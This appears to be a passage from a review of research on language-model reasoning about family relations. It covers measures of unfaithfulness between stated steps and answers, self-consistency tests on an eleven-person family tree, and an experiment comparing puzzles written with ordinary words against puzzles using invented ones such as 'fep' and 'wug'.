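Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the connection more directly. They draw a graph of the solution in which each step is linked to the earlier steps that justify it. Then they estimate how much the model's predictions actually depend on earlier steps, and divide this dependence into two parts:

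*D* = *D*₁ + *D*₂

*D*₂ is the dependence on steps that justify the one being written, and *D*₁ is the rest. The share *D*₁/*D* is the paper's measure of unfaithfulness. Suppose a model writes that Paul is Clara's brother and Theo is Paul's son, and concludes that Theo is Clara's nephew. If its choice of "nephew" also depends on an earlier line about Clara's mother, that dependence counts toward *D*₁ because that line isn't one of the stated reasons.

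On mathematical and multi-hop problems, Liu and colleagues found that models were less certain of their answers when those answers were less faithful to their stated steps. But unfaithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. This makes it hard to infer a model's procedure from a high score, because a model can be right for reasons that its explanation leaves out and can also follow its stated steps to a wrong answer.

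Other researchers corrupt a step and measure the effect on the answer, or train a model to forget what the step states. According to the review in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), one study of this kind found a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through a solution, after which changing a step no longer affected the answer. If the same were true of CLUTRR, and a model wrote nine steps for a ten-fact chain, changing any of the last one to three steps would not affect its answer. The earlier steps could still have contributed to it.

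### One family and 102 questions

Someone who has worked out a family tree can answer any question about it consistently. CLUTRR has only one question per story, so a model may answer correctly without a coherent picture of the family. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models ten facts about 11 people in four generations, such as that C is the son of E and E is the husband of F, and then asked for the relation between one pair after another.

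Eleven people form 110 ordered pairs. The list of allowed answers has no suitable name for eight of these (it has no word for a great-uncle, for example), and the published error rates, which are for models that are now old, are all consistent with a total of 102 pairs. If that is the total, GPT-o4-mini got two pairs wrong (1.96%) and GPT-4o got 14 wrong (13.73%). DeepSeek-R1 got 9.80% wrong, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 68.63% wrong.

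When the facts are supplied, the score is an error rate, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, although they present the figures as measures of inconsistency. A model with one coherent but mistaken family tree could score worse than one whose few errors contradict each other. Some of the errors were clearly contradictions, though. DeepSeek-R1 made E the great-grandfather of one person and the grandmother of another, so it can't have used the same family tree for both answers.

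The test shares a weakness with CLUTRR, which is that some answers depend on unstated assumptions about the family. C is the son of E, and A is the daughter of E's wife, F, so one can conclude that C and A are brother and sister only by assuming that neither is a stepchild. Lin and colleagues report that relations by marriage caused many of the errors, and some of those answers might be right for a family with a second marriage. But a second marriage can't explain answers that make the same person a grandmother and a great-grandfather. At the other end of the range, GPT-o4-mini made only two errors, so its answers can't contain much inconsistency. Its results are about what one would expect from a model that works out each pair by a procedure and rarely makes a mistake.

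### Does dependence on familiar words rule out abstract reasoning?

The remaining argument concerns indifference to wording:

1. If a model reasoned about relations abstractly, it would do equally well whatever words expressed them, provided it knew what the words meant.
2. Models do worse when a prompt uses invented words, even though it defines them.
3. They therefore don't reason abstractly.

Pashby's experiment with 500 pairs of family puzzles is the best evidence for the second premise. For each model, he counted how many puzzles it solved only in one version and how many only in the other. If wording made no difference, the two counts should be about equal. The last column gives the gap between them when the models could use up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The other columns are for answers without visible working.

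| Model | Solved only with ordinary words | Solved only with invented words | Gap, points | Gap with reasoning, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 203 | 25 | 35.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 135 | 2 | 26.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 4 | 12.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 32 | 5 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

In one puzzle, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the puzzle used ordinary words. When it used "fep" for marriage and "wug" for parenthood instead, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". Pashby warns against drawing conclusions about typical errors from one case.

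The gap between scores with ordinary words and with invented ones varies by relation. Much of Qwen3.8-Max's gap came from 66 puzzles about great-aunts and great-uncles. It solved 428 of the other 434 puzzles with ordinary words and 422 with invented ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The other three models had gaps of 9 to 42 points on those 434 puzzles.

Reasoning closed the gap in the three smaller models mainly by improving their results on invented words. But when limited to 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on those words than with reasoning switched off, perhaps because they had to answer before they had finished reasoning.

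Pashby also varied how the models gave their answers, using a second set of puzzles with irrelevant relatives added. When Gemma 4 31B had to name the relation unaided, its gap between ordinary and invented words was 35.6 points. The gap fell to 4.0 when the prompt listed the 15 possible answers, and to 0.4 when the model had to reply with a letter that stood for one of them. For Qwen3.8-27B, the list reversed the gap, from 11.6 points in favour of ordinary words to 9.8 in favour of invented ones. A list of answers doesn't help a model apply definitions or combine relations, so Gemma could probably already do both. The list may have cued the familiar words, or just made it easier to find the right one.

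Pashby's own conclusion is narrower than the argument's. He rejects the hypothesis that the whole process of reading, combining and answering is indifferent to wording. That still leaves room for a method of combining relations that doesn't depend on wording, applied after a sometimes faulty translation. He tried telling the models not to translate, but they ignored the instruction. He also lists several limits of the experiment:

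- The puzzles are artificial and their chains are short.
- The versions with invented words are longer, have a different syntax and sometimes give the facts in another order, so the words themselves may not be responsible for the whole gap.
- The models ran under somewhat different conditions, mostly with one random seed.
- Even the invented versions require an English answer, except where the models replied with letters.

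The first premise is also open to question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and language models both solve everyday problems by relating them to familiar patterns, at various levels of abstraction. On this account, pattern matching is how neural networks, including brains, normally solve problems, rather than a poor substitute for reasoning. The paper predicts that irrelevant details will influence both people and models, and that neither will find it equally easy to put every object into every role. If that is right, a gap between "parent" and "wug" can't show that a model lacks something people have.

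Pashby didn't test people on his puzzles, so nobody knows how large their gap would be. Many people would probably make mistakes with "fep" and "wug" if they had to answer at once, but far fewer would if they had time to write "married" and "parent" above the invented words. The three smaller models improved in much the same way when they could reason before answering.
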